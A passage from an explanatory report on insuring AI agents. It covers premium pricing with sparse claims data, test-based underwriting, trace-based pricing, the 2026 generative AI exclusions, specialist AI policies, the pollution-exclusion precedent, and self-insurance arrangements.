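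The insurer's claims record is thus consistent with a fair premium of $52,000 or $200,000. To lower the limit to 0.1 percent, the insurer would need 3,000 policy-years without a large loss, which would take 30 years with 100 customers. The frequency of small mistakes is much easier to estimate, because the retailers' agents make about 15,000 of them in three years, enough for an estimate accurate to within about 2 percent.

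An insurer that underestimates the chance of a large loss may not find out quickly. Suppose it charges $52,000 and the true chance is 1 percent. After expenses, it has $3.9 million a year to pay claims that average $12 million a year. But in about 37 percent of years no large loss occurs, and the insurer keeps $1.9 million. After a good first year, it could sell more policies at the same price, and competitors could match that price.

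Insurers have priced rare disasters before with few past claims to go on. Trout and colleagues note that nuclear insurers' prices were remarkably accurate by the 1970s despite very limited data. But engineers could break a reactor accident down into failures of valves, pumps and operators, and estimate the likelihood of many of those separately. The reactor also stayed much the same from year to year. Nobody can yet break down a language model's failures this way, and its developer may replace the model during the policy term.

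### Tests in place of claims

Trout and colleagues propose to fill the gap with two kinds of test. Performance evaluations measure how often the agent fails on realistic tasks. In red teaming, testers try to make the agent do harm, and the worst harm they cause indicates how severe a loss could be. Trout and colleagues compare red teaming to crash-testing cars.

For the retailer, the insurer might run the agent through 20,000 simulated conversations in a copy of the shop. If the agent makes ten mistakes, the estimated rate is one in 2,000 conversations, or 50 mistakes a year. With so few mistakes to go on, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 92 a year, but even 92 would cost only $37,000. The red team would try to talk the agent into revealing customer records or ordering far too much stock. If the agent can read only one customer's record at a time and cannot place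 an order above $50,000, the red team may find no way to cause a $10 million loss.

Neither test measures the chance of the large loss, which the premium depends on most. Red teaming can show that a loss is possible, but an insurer can't convert a team's success after a week of trying into an annual probability. The rule of three again limits performance evaluations. A 1 percent chance per year, spread over 100,000 conversations, is one in 10 million conversations, so the insurer would need 30 million simulated conversations without a disaster to rule out a higher rate. At one cent each, they would cost $300,000, more than the premium. They would also have to include whatever unusual circumstances cause the disaster.

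Underwriters can also use benchmarks and chaos tests. Benchmarks test many models on the same questions, so they help to compare systems but give little information about a particular deployment. In chaos tests, engineers feed one agent in a group false data or broken instructions and check whether the other agents contain the error or spread it. Trout and colleagues want insurers to repeat their tests regularly because the models and the methods of attacking them change from month to month.

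Some people in the industry doubt that any of this is good enough for pricing. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, Joerg Proeve, a consultant and former chief operating officer of a cyber insurance agency, writes that an underwriter needs a proven link from test scores to the frequency of losses, then to their size, then to the losses of a whole portfolio, and that he has seen no public demonstration of one. A model's measured rate of false statements changes with the questions, the evaluator, the model version and the business that uses it. Proeve also cites a June 2026 report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose".

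Some evidence suggests that test results carry over poorly to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared two estimates of the length of task AI can manage, one based on benchmarks and the other on figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based lengths were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam converted the benchmark figures from another index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But if AI does this much worse outside the laboratory, an underwriter can't assume that failure rates measured in tests will hold in real work.

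Trout and colleagues argue that tests examine the applicant's own agent as it is today, including its instructions and safeguards, while an industry average covers many different agents as they were some time ago. This seems right, and it makes tests useful for ranking applicants, which is easier than putting a dollar figure on each applicant's risk. The comparison with crash tests supports testing but also shows its limits, because researchers could check car-safety ratings against deaths on real roads. Somebody will have to check agents' test scores against claims in the same way, so tests can reduce the need for claims data but not remove it.

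Proeve also complains that the firms testing agents are often the ones selling the insurance, so their results are not independent. Optimists reply that a seller who pays the claims will test carefully. This argument is weaker for an agency whose policies are backed by another insurer, as AIUC's are by Beazley, according to Insurance Thought Leadership. But such an agency will not keep its backer for long if its policies lose money.

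Without trustworthy tests, most technology companies still pay a premium based on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, as they would for payroll software. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, proposes to build the price from five kinds of evidence instead:

- an inventory of what the agent does and what it may change;
- the strength of controls such as approval steps, logs and the ability to undo actions;
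- a library of loss scenarios;
- the cost of similar losses in other kinds of insurance;
- a map of the suppliers that many policyholders share.

For the retailer, an underwriter could estimate the cost of exposed customer records from cyber insurance, where such losses are common. The underwriter would still rely largely on judgment for the probability that an agent exposes them.

### Losses from weaker agents

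Claims data on agents also go out of date unusually fast because the underlying models improve so quickly. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures this progress by a model's time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues (2025) put the horizon of the best models at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 131 days since 2023. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

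At that pace, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. The tasks are largely software tasks, so other work may change more slowly. The estimate of the pace seems fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time matters more to an underwriter who wants to know how quickly claims data become outdated.

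If the insurer takes three years to collect its 300 policy-years, the earliest data will describe agents with perhaps a thousandth of the horizon of the latest ones. The newer agents won't necessarily be more dangerous. A better model makes fewer mistakes on a given task, but its owner is likely to trust it with longer tasks and more authority. Old data may therefore overstate how often agents fail and understate how much a failure costs.

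AIUC estimates that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent from 2023 to 2025, which fits the first half of this. Its incident index averages four series: incidents in the public AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures, and Anthropic's disclosures. The disclosures cover events such as banned accounts. The usage index combines user numbers, messages, the amount of text that models process, and business spending, which gets double weight.

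The result doesn't depend on any single series. When AIUC left out one series at a time, incidents per unit of use in 2025 ranged from 11 to 31 percent of their 2023 level. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 combinations it tried with one or two series missing. But this check can't detect a bias that most of the series share. Trout and colleagues suspect that the public database misses a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine, and companies have reason not to disclose their failures. The estimate also rests on only three annual figures, with some 2023 data missing, and mixes actual harms with harms that the companies prevented. Most of the usage data come from consumers, while insurers mainly want to know about businesses and their agents.

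The only comparison based on a single company's data shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12 percent. The real fall may have been larger, because better detection would increase the number of actions and reports. The 80 percent figure is therefore decent evidence that incidents grew more slowly than use, but weak evidence of how large the difference was.

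An insurer also has to know how much the incidents cost. If incidents per unit of use fall by 80 percent while the average cost of one rises fivefold, the expected loss per unit of use stays the same. Trout and colleagues argue that the worst losses are growing. They contrast the refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented with a 2025 lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company. The company alleges that it lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of false claims from Google's AI search feature. Trout and colleagues also think some of the recent wrongful-death suits could each settle for millions or tens of millions.

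These striking examples don't amount to a measured trend. Several are allegations that no court has decided. The record loss should also rise as incidents accumulate, even if nothing has become more dangerous, because the worst of four incidents tends to be worse than a single incident. An upward trend is still plausible, since owners now let agents do more.

### Well-guarded and poorly guarded agents

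An underwriter who knows the correct average loss can still misprice individual policies, because deployers differ and some know more about their agents than the insurer does. Suppose half of the 100 retailers require an employee to approve unusual actions and have the 0.1 percent chance of a large loss. The other half skip this step and have the 1 percent chance. An underwriter who sees only revenue and headcount can't tell them apart and charges everyone the average expected loss of $75,000, plus loading. The careful retailers pay more than two and a half times their own expected loss, so some of them leave. If half of them leave, the average expected loss for the remaining retailers rises to $90,000. If all of them leave, it reaches $120,000, because the insurer then covers only retailers that skip the approval step.

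Agents that look alike from outside can differ this much. Trout and colleagues report that when researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from comparably capable models, the results varied dramatically, apparently because the developers had installed different safeguards. The questionnaires insurers rely on may not reveal such differences. Proeve recalls that applicants for cyber insurance would say they required a second proof of identity at login, but half the time they had not set it up properly.

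Adverse selection occurs when buyers know how risky they are, and many companies that deploy AI agents may not know. In a Deloitte survey cited by Trout and colleagues, only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. If neither the insurer nor the buyer can judge the risk, the insurer may still misprice it, but the safest customers have less reason to leave.

An insurer can sometimes sort its customers without inspecting them. The economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that insurers can offer a set of policies from which low-risk and high-risk buyers will choose differently. Suppose the insurer takes $10,000 off the premium for any retailer that agrees to bear 20 percent of a large loss. The retailer's share would be $2 million, which costs a careful retailer $2,000 a year on average and a careless one $20,000, so the offer attracts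 only careful retailers. But the careful retailer ends up with less cover than it wanted, and a $2 million loss might be enough to ruin it.

An insurer could instead observe the safeguards directly, but it can't learn which payments an agent may approve from the outside scans that work in cyber insurance. Proeve adds that companies hesitate to open their systems to an insurer that might use what it finds to dispute a claim. Insurers also have a reason not to look, because one that finds a weakness and does nothing about it could be sued.

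### Pricing the customer, the task and the trace

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing each piece of work an agent does instead of the agent as a product. Its unit of insurance combines a customer, a task and a trace (the log of the agent's actions). The same database command might be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic at a bank, so an insurer can't set the price from the model's name alone.

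Fixed rules turn the trace into a dollar amount. Each action gets a score for irreversibility, from 0 for reading a file to 1 for permanent deletion. This score is multiplied by a weighted sum of four others: how much the action could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when in the task it acted, and how clearly the log would link a loss to the action. Reading any number of files therefore adds no risk. The rules combine the action scores into a probability of failure, giving extra weight to the most dangerous actions. They then calculate the dollar amount from this probability, the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the policy.

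The premium has a part for the expected loss and a part for the tail:

premium = (1 + *θ*) × expected loss + *λ* × average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases

Here *θ* is an ordinary proportional loading and *λ* sets how much the insurer charges for tail risk. In one example, an agent repairs code and then updates a company's live database. Six of its ten actions only read files, and almost all the risk comes from the update, which it runs without a trial run. Xu and colleagues put the chance of failure at 22.1 percent and its cost at $29,200, so the expected loss is $6,453. They estimate the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases at $18,327. With *θ* at 0.05, *λ* at 0.3 and a $50 fee, the premium is $12,324.

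The tail figure looks too low. More than 5 percent of runs fail, so the worst 5 percent are all failures and should cost at least $29,200 on average, which would raise the premium to about $15,600. At either premium, the customer would do better to have an engineer check the update first, which costs $80 in the paper's model. The paper's system would raise an alert just before the update.

For the online retailer with the 0.1 percent chance, the same formula and settings give about $97,500, compared with $52,000 in the earlier calculation. The figure is higher because the formula charges each policy for its own worst years, as if the insurer had no other customers. This is cautious, but it gives up part of the saving that makes pooling worthwhile.

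Xu and colleagues tested their method on 25,000 simulated tasks. A flat price for everyone differed from the true expected loss by $17,700 on average, and pricing by customer, task and trace cut the error to $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while financial customers were subsidised by up to $55,000. In the simulation, low-risk customers then left and the flat price rose towards the cost of covering the riskiest, much as with the careful retailers.

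The size of the subsidy follows almost directly from the assumptions. The simulation assumes that financial tasks fail 15 percent of the time and that each failure costs $501,000 on average, so the expected loss is about $75,000 per task. The expected loss is about $2,900 for coding, $1,300 for web and support work, and $300 for documents. The average of the four is about $20,000, so a document customer overpays by nearly that much and a financial customer underpays by about $55,000. Few firms would keep using an agent that lost half a million dollars on about one task in seven, so although the subsidy is probably real, its size in practice could be very different.

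The drop in pricing error is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulation generated each trace from the task's true probability of failure plus a little noise, which guaranteed that the traces would be informative. On 5,000 logs from real coding agents, the trace score ranked a failed run above a successful one about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 68 percent for a trained neural network. The simulated price also uses the log of the task being insured, which an underwriter who quotes in advance won't have. The underwriter would have to use the customer's earlier logs or change the price as the agent works.

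The study used no actual insurance claims. Its dollar amounts come from public incidents, wage data and assumptions, even where the logs are real. Expert reviewers left 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but they fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in only 54 percent of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest. Xu and colleagues say the results can help rank pricing methods but should not serve as actual rates.

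Their findings on solvency depend less on how well traces predict failure. Premiums covered claims and costs in only 23.8 percent of simulated portfolios with *λ* at 0.3, and in 79.8 percent with *λ* at 1. With a rival formula that lacked this charge for the tail, the figures were 1.7 and 4.5 percent. The simulated insurers had no capital or reinsurance, so real ones would fare better, but a more accurate probability can't keep an insurer solvent if it charges too little for rare losses. Higher tail charges also drove away buyers. Better prices alone didn't reduce losses, which fell only when the system also used the traces to decide when a person should step in. Xu and colleagues also show that better prices can't protect an insurer against a fault that hits all its customers at once.

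### Why a bounded role is easier to price

Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer can cover an agent in a defined role, such as translation, coding or compliance review, but not an unrestricted general-purpose agent. A role in their sense fixes the kind of task, limits the agent's permissions and produces records an underwriter can compare.

The argument rests partly on a theorem about how many past tasks an insurer needs before pricing by trace reliably beats a flat price. That number grows in proportion to the number of features that describe a trace. If an underwriter records five features for each action and the role allows at most 20 actions, a trace has at most 100 features. An agent that may use any tool for any length of time has no such limit, so no fixed number of past tasks is sure to be enough. The insurer also needs four times as many past tasks if the traces explain half as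 much of the variation in losses.

An insurer could always summarise an unrestricted agent's behaviour in a few numbers, and Xu and colleagues accept that prediction might then be possible. They object that neither the customer nor the claims handler could check why the insurer had put a task in one category rather than another. This is a reasonable objection to a pricing method, but it doesn't show that such an agent is uninsurable. Insurers cover company directors, whose work is about as open-ended as any, by capping what they will pay and charging a fairly crude price. They could do the same for general-purpose agents, though there would be more adverse selection. Xu and colleagues allow for this by listing explicit caps among the conditions for covering open-ended agents.

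The theorem also assumes that the past tasks are independent and come from the same distribution as future ones. A new model can break that assumption even if the role stays the same, so an insurer may have to start collecting data again each time the developer replaces the model. Xu and colleagues recommend a new assessment or a revised premium after a major model upgrade.

Permissions are easier to keep fixed than models. Zhu would make them a main basis for the price, looking at whether the agent can move money, write to outsiders, change live systems or make decisions about people. An underwriter can check most of these before quoting, even with no past claims to go on. For example, if the retailer caps its agent's orders at $50,000 a day, the insurer knows the most that a day of bad orders can cost, whichever model the agent runs on.

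## What insurers now cover and exclude

An insurer pays only for losses that fall within the wording of its policy, even if it can estimate an AI agent's losses well. As of December 2026, most companies that use agents have no policy that names AI. They rely on cyber, professional liability and general liability policies, which insurers wrote with hackers, faulty work and injured visitors in mind.

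### One data leak under three policies

Suppose a firm sells appointment software to dental clinics and lets its AI support agent read patient records to answer the clinics' questions. A clinic asks for a sample report. The agent builds one from the real records of 50,000 patients and posts it at a public web address. The agent used only the access it had, and nobody broke in. The firm spends $400,000 on investigators and letters to patients. The clinics claim $600,000 for lost business, and the patients sue and settle for $1 million.

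The firm would look first to its cyber insurer. Cyber policies can cover all these kinds of cost, but usually only after an event that the policy defines. If that event is unauthorised access to the firm's systems, the insurer can refuse to pay any of the $2 million, because the firm authorised the access. Many policies also cover wrongful disclosure of personal data, and under one of those the insurer will probably pay most of the $2 million. Karthik Ramakrishnan, whose company Armilla sells AI insurance, told Reuters that the harder cases are those with no conventional attacker (*As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, Claims Journal, 2026). CSIS notes that if a policy defines a "user" as an employee or contractor, the insurer may not cover what an agent does.

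Professional liability insurance covers customers' losses from faulty work. For technology companies, it is called technology errors and omissions insurance. The clinics' $600,000 loss fits this cover well. The firm's own $400,000 loss does not, because the policy covers claims by others, and the insurer may refuse the patients' $1 million if the policy leaves privacy claims to cyber insurance. Some insurers, including Chubb and Beazley, sell technology and cyber cover in a single form, according to Zhu, which should leave fewer gaps. A clinic that ran the same agent itself would have more trouble claiming, because its professional policy covers dental work.

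General liability insurance covers bodily injury, damage to tangible property, and a group of wrongs called personal and advertising injury, which includes publishing material that violates someone's privacy. The standard American form has not counted electronic data as tangible property since 2001, so a firm sued over exposed data would have to rely on the privacy clause. In 2016 a federal appeals court applied that clause and made Travelers defend Portal Healthcare Solutions, a company accused of leaving patients' records open to anyone who searched online. But insurers had introduced a standard exclusion for disclosures of personal information in 2014, and many policies now include it.

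| Policy | Firm's own costs ($400,000) | Clinics' claims ($600,000) | Patients' suit ($1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, unauthorised access only | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Cyber, any wrongful disclosure | Pays | Depends on wording | Pays |
| Technology errors and omissions, no privacy cover | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| General liability with the 2014 exclusion | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

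These are likely outcomes, before retentions, and a court could disagree with any of them. A firm with the narrow cyber policy and both other policies would recover $600,000 of its $2 million. With the broader cyber policy, it could recover the full $2 million, although the cyber and professional insurers might argue over which of them owes the clinics' $600,000.

### Silent coverage

None of these policies mentions AI, and insurers call their exposure to AI losses under them "silent coverage". Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent. The figure can only be a rough estimate, because insurers know little about how their customers use AI. According to CSIS, the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in mid-2025 and warned that most answers were based on opinion rather than data.

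When a policy does not mention AI agents, the policyholder can benefit, because American courts generally resolve ambiguities against the insurer that wrote the policy. A broad promise to cover property damage will therefore usually include damage by an agent unless another clause excludes it. But the policyholder may have to sue to find out whether the damage is covered, and the insurer has collected no premium for the risk.

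Insurers learned from cyberattacks how expensive unclear policy wording could be. In 2017 the NotPetya malware disabled computers around the world, and the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. Its insurers invoked an exclusion for acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled the following year. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, had meanwhile told its members to state in their policies whether they covered cyber losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes insurers as following this precedent with AI.

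### The exclusions of 2026

Many American general liability insurers build their policies on forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three optional exclusions for generative AI that ISO introduced in January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for a company's products and completed work. Either of the first two would give the dental software firm's general liability insurer a second reason to refuse the patients' claim.

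ISO defines generative AI as a machine-learning system with "the ability to create content or responses". Agents that run on language models easily fit this definition. Trout and colleagues consider it workable for an exclusion, but object that it doesn't distinguish simple content generators from agents that plan and act. According to CSIS, ISO confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions for agentic AI, which suggests that it also sees a difference.

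CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites an April report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.

These figures are a better measure of how many insurers want the option to exclude AI than of how many customers have lost cover. AIG obtained permission to use an exclusion but has said it has no current plans to do so. In July, Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Jergler that she expected rapid adoption, though she thought some insurers would hesitate because broad exclusions make a policy harder to sell.

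Insurers had begun adopting generative AI exclusions by late summer. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counted 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force. He found no replacement product from an "admitted" insurer, meaning one that has a state licence and generally files its policies with the regulator. In September, Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reported that thousands of general liability policies had the ISO exclusion. The United States has about six million firms with employees, so this is still a small share, but it could grow quickly as annual policies are renewed.

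The approval rate is also weak evidence of whether AI is insurable. State regulators monitor insurers' solvency and protect consumers, but they generally don't tell insurers which commercial risks to take. Surplus-lines insurers, which specialise in unusual risks, mostly don't need approval for their policy wording, so the filings leave out much of what they do.

Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to underwriters, argues that many businesses have lost AI cover without buying a replacement (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). This is plausible for businesses whose policies have already renewed with an exclusion, but the known counts are too small to show that it is common.

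A new exclusion can't remove cover that an insurer has already sold. General liability policies usually cover injuries that happen during the policy year, even if the victim sues much later. An insurer that excludes AI in 2026 may therefore keep paying for years for AI injuries that happened in 2025.

### The dispute over "arising out of"

CG 40 47 excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that a policyholder and an insurer can read very differently. Suppose a roofing contractor asks a chatbot to write the day's work orders. The crew goes to the right house, where a worker drops a tile on a pedestrian. Without the work order, the crew would have been somewhere else, so on the broadest reading the injury arose out of generative AI and the insurer owes nothing. On a narrower reading, the exclusion applies only if the chatbot's output was a real cause of the injury,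 as it would be if scaffolding collapsed because the chatbot had made up a safe load for it.

American courts often take "arising out of" to require only some causal connection. But they tend to read exclusions narrowly, and they make the insurer prove that an exclusion applies. States will probably reach different answers.

The definition of generative AI is also open to dispute. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, describes a badly calibrated AI vision system that passes an entire defective production run, causing thousands of identical claims. The system doesn't generate text or images, but an insurer could argue that its decision on each item is a "response".

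Leung and colleagues listed 55 ways in which AI can cause losses and compared them with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that the ISO forms excluded only three of the 55 when read narrowly, but they warn that a broad reading would exclude many more.

The insurer W. R. Berkley has proposed much wider wording, which excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Leung and colleagues found that one Berkley exclusion captured 39 of the 55. The word "alleged" matters because a liability insurer normally has to pay to defend a lawsuit if the allegations fall within the policy, even if they are false. Under Berkley's wording, a policyholder could lose that cover because a plaintiff wrongly blamed AI.

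A shrewd plaintiff may therefore leave AI out of the complaint to preserve the insurance coverage. The pedestrian suing the roofer could do this easily, but the dental patients would find it harder because their whole claim rests on the agent's mistake.

If records are too poor to reconstruct what an agent did, an insurer may be unable to prove that an AI exclusion applies, and a customer with an AI policy may be unable to prove that the agent caused the loss. Zhu therefore proposes that policies require customers to keep logs, approval records and model histories.

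### Why cyber insurers have mostly kept AI

Cyber insurers, by contrast, were mostly clarifying how their policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions, Reuters reported in August 2026, citing eight executives as well as analysts. Serene Davis, global head of cyber at the insurer QBE, called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". Beazley said that companies want AI risks included in their broad cyber policies and that it was developing new cover.

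A general liability insurer may lose little business by excluding AI, at least if it reads the exclusion narrowly, because a customer such as a roofer buys the cover for risks like falling tiles. A cyber insurer that excluded AI would exclude a growing share of the losses its customers most want to insure. The broker Aon forecasts that nearly 20 percent of cyberattacks will involve generative AI by 2027, according to Claims Journal.

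But the executives work in the industry that sells this cover, and their assurances have limits. QBE says it will keep covering losses when AI leads to a conventional cyber incident, but that may not help a firm whose agent leaked data without such an incident. Jenny Soubra of Verisk told Reuters that some insurers are discussing exclusions for failures of a shared model. Other insurers may decline to treat an agent's costly decision as a cyber event if the agent was acting as designed.

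An insurer can also cut cover sharply without excluding AI losses. CSIS reports that some insurers still cover these losses in their cyber and professional policies but cap payment at a small part of the policy's limit. If the dental software firm had $5 million of cyber cover with a $250,000 cap on AI losses, it would recover at most $250,000 for an AI loss from that policy.

CSIS overstates the retreat in one respect. It reproduces a Geneva Association table, adapted from work by Aon, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of corporate insurance. Of the 112 combinations, coverage is available for 13, limited for nine and excluded for 90. But companies buy separate policies for separate risks, and don't expect general liability insurance to cover discrimination in hiring. A risk that one policy covers and the other seven exclude adds seven exclusions to the table, even though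 a company with the right policy is covered.

### Policies that name AI

A few insurers and underwriting agencies sell affirmative coverage, which names the AI losses it covers. Five of the better-known products differ mainly in what triggers a payout.

| Product | Pays when | Limit | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure (2018) | A model performs below an agreed level | Varies with the guarantee | Both sides can measure performance |
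| Armilla (April 2025) | AI errors or underperformance cause damage | $25 million | Armilla assesses the AI system |
| AIUC (July 2025) | An AI agent causes harm | $50 million | An audit against AIUC's own standard |
| Testudo (January 2026) | Someone sues over the customer's generative AI | At most $50 million | The claim arrives during the policy period |
| CFC (June 2026) | AI causes a loss under one of seven kinds of CFC policy | Varies with the policy | The customer holds one of those policies |

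Suppose a vendor guarantees that its mortgage-screening tool will judge 95 percent of applications correctly, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. If the tool gets only 91 percent right, Munich Re pays without anyone having to prove carelessness. But the payment may not match the loss. A lender could lose a lot of money on a few bad loans even if the tool stays above 95 percent. The dental software firm would get nothing under such a policy if its agent made only one error that year.

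AIUC's cover fits the leak better. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that, when AIUC launched, one example of a loss it might cover was a sales agent accidentally exposing customers' personal information. Testudo's policy might cover the patients' lawsuit but probably not the cost of the firm's letters to them, because litigation triggers the policy. It covers only claims made during the policy period, so later court rulings affect its price less.

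The products also vary in breadth. Leung and colleagues found that AIUC's public materials covered 44 of the 55 risks in their study, Armilla's 30, Testudo's 22 and Munich Re's 12. They counted a risk as covered if a product page named it, even without seeing the contract, so they treat their totals as upper bounds. Insurers may interpret the contracts more narrowly than their marketing suggests.

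Some products exclude the customers who most need them. In 2024, AXA XL added generative AI cover to its cyber policy, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models. The cover excludes users of outside services such as ChatGPT, even though most businesses use someone else's model. CSIS points out that an underwriter can check a model more easily when the customer controls it.

Buying an AI policy on top of a cyber policy can also lead to more disputes over which insurer pays. Armilla and the Lloyd's insurer Chaucer try to prevent this with a package called Vanguard AI, which sets in advance how they will divide a loss that combines a cyberattack, a technology failure and an AI error. Zhu considers it the clearest public answer to the problem.

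According to CSIS, specialist AI products cover at most $25 million to $50 million per insured. This would be plenty for most firms, and even the lower figure is more than twelve times the cost of the dental leak. Trout and colleagues think the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much cover as current products offer, and describe those products as expensive, scarce and often narrow. AI laboratories have had to arrange their own cover.

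Insurers do not publish how much AI cover they have sold or how many claims they have paid. American regulators collect separate data on premiums and losses for cyber insurance, and Trout and colleagues want them to do the same for AI. Until then, outsiders can compare the terms of these policies but not how reliably insurers pay claims.

Predictions about the market's size also deserve scepticism. In 2025 AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, predicted a $500 billion market for agent insurance by 2030. Munich Re estimates that the entire cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion last year and will reach about $28 billion by 2030, roughly one-eighteenth of Kvist's figure.

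### The pollution exclusions

CSIS sees the exclusions as a retreat by insurers that cannot price AI risk. Trout and colleagues call them a "healthy market correction", although they worry that insurers that leave will have no clear way to return. The head of AI insurance at Munich Re, which sells AI cover, predicts that companies will buy back the cover they have lost.

Some evidence supports CSIS's view. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re said in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not currently model, underwrite or price AI risks. But this shows only that insurers haven't priced AI within general liability policies. Leung and colleagues found eight products sold as covering false statements by AI, and they treat exclusion as a choice by particular insurers, not a finding that the risk is uninsurable. Lam adds that without exclusions an underwriter might reject a customer altogether.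 A roofer who loses AI cover is better off than one who loses the whole policy, provided the insurer does not use the exclusion to refuse claims unrelated to AI, such as those over falling tiles.

American insurers did something similar with pollution. In 1966 they widened the standard general liability policy to include harm from gradual exposure, which allowed claims for slow leaks. From 1970 they excluded pollution unless the discharge was "sudden and accidental". Policyholders argued that "sudden" could mean unexpected, so a leak lasting years might still be covered, and state courts split. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which made companies pay to clean up old waste sites even if they had broken no rules at the time. By 1986 insurers had adopted the much broader "absolute pollution exclusion".

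The broader wording did not end the disputes. In *American States v. Koloms* (1997), a faulty furnace filled a building with carbon monoxide, and the Illinois Supreme Court held that the pollution exclusion applied only to traditional environmental pollution. A year later, in *Deni Associates v. State Farm*, Florida's Supreme Court applied the exclusion literally to ammonia that spilled from an office blueprint machine. Courts could easily split the same way over whether an AI exclusion applies to a work order that a chatbot wrote.

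In *Morton International v. General Accident* (1993), New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to enforce the 1970 pollution exclusion as written, because the industry had presented it to regulators as a clarification when it sharply reduced cover. An insurer that tells regulators a sweeping AI exclusion is only a clarification takes a similar risk.

Insurers were selling specialised pollution policies by the late 1970s, but most of those insurers left the market in the mid-1980s. In November 1985 more than half of the country's land-disposal sites for hazardous waste lost permission to operate, after their owners failed to certify that they met federal rules on groundwater monitoring and financial responsibility, which included insurance. The scarcity of insurance made the rules much harder to meet, though not all of the sites closed for lack of it. The market recovered in the 1990s, and dozens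 of insurers now sell pollution cover, typically for named sites and for claims made during the policy period.

The pollution exclusions were therefore a step towards specialised coverage, but the first attempt mostly failed, and a reliable market took about twenty years to develop. AI insurance has had a faster start, since Munich Re, Armilla and AIUC were all selling cover before the ISO exclusions took effect. But the first pollution insurers also began selling before they knew how courts would treat their policies or how large the claims would be. If AI insurers keep offering the same coverage limits after their first large claims, that will be better evidence that they can price the risk than new product launches are.

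## Risk that firms and investors carry themselves

A firm that can't buy AI insurance, or doesn't want it, can still arrange in advance who will pay when an agent fails. These arrangements often cost less than insurance because they avoid much of the loading, but they leave different people with a reason to take care.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Cheaper than insurance when | Incentive it leaves |
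|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | The deployer | Losses are small and frequent, or the firm is very large | The deployer gains from every loss it prevents |
| Captive insurer | The deployer's corporate group | The group has many similar risks, or insurers charge high loadings | The group gains from every loss it prevents, and can charge careless divisions more |
| Vendor indemnity | The vendor | The vendor knows the product much better than an insurer could | The vendor fixes faults, but the customer may take less care |
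| Service guarantee | The vendor, usually up to its fee | Both sides can measure performance | The vendor improves whatever the guarantee measures |
| Escrow | The vendor, by losing its fee | The buyer can check the work before paying | The vendor does good work, as far as the buyer can tell |
| Posted collateral | The vendor, up to the amount posted | Jobs are short | The vendor takes care to protect its own money |

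### Retentions and captives

The online retailer saves about $7,000 a year by paying for its agent's $20,000 of small mistakes itself instead of insuring them. If a $5,000 repair halves the mistakes, the retailer also immediately starts saving $10,000 a year, whereas an insured retailer would have to wait for its insurer to notice and lower the premium.

A $10 million loss might ruin that retailer, but a large bank could pay it out of a few days' profit. Very large firms can therefore retain much bigger losses. *Corporate Insurance Strategy* (1993), by the economists Neil Doherty and Clifford Smith, describes how the oil company BP reversed the usual advice: it mostly stopped insuring losses above $10 million but let its managers keep insuring smaller ones. BP reasoned that insurers competed hard for small risks and handled small claims well, but that few could pay for an oil disaster or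 knew as much about one as BP did.

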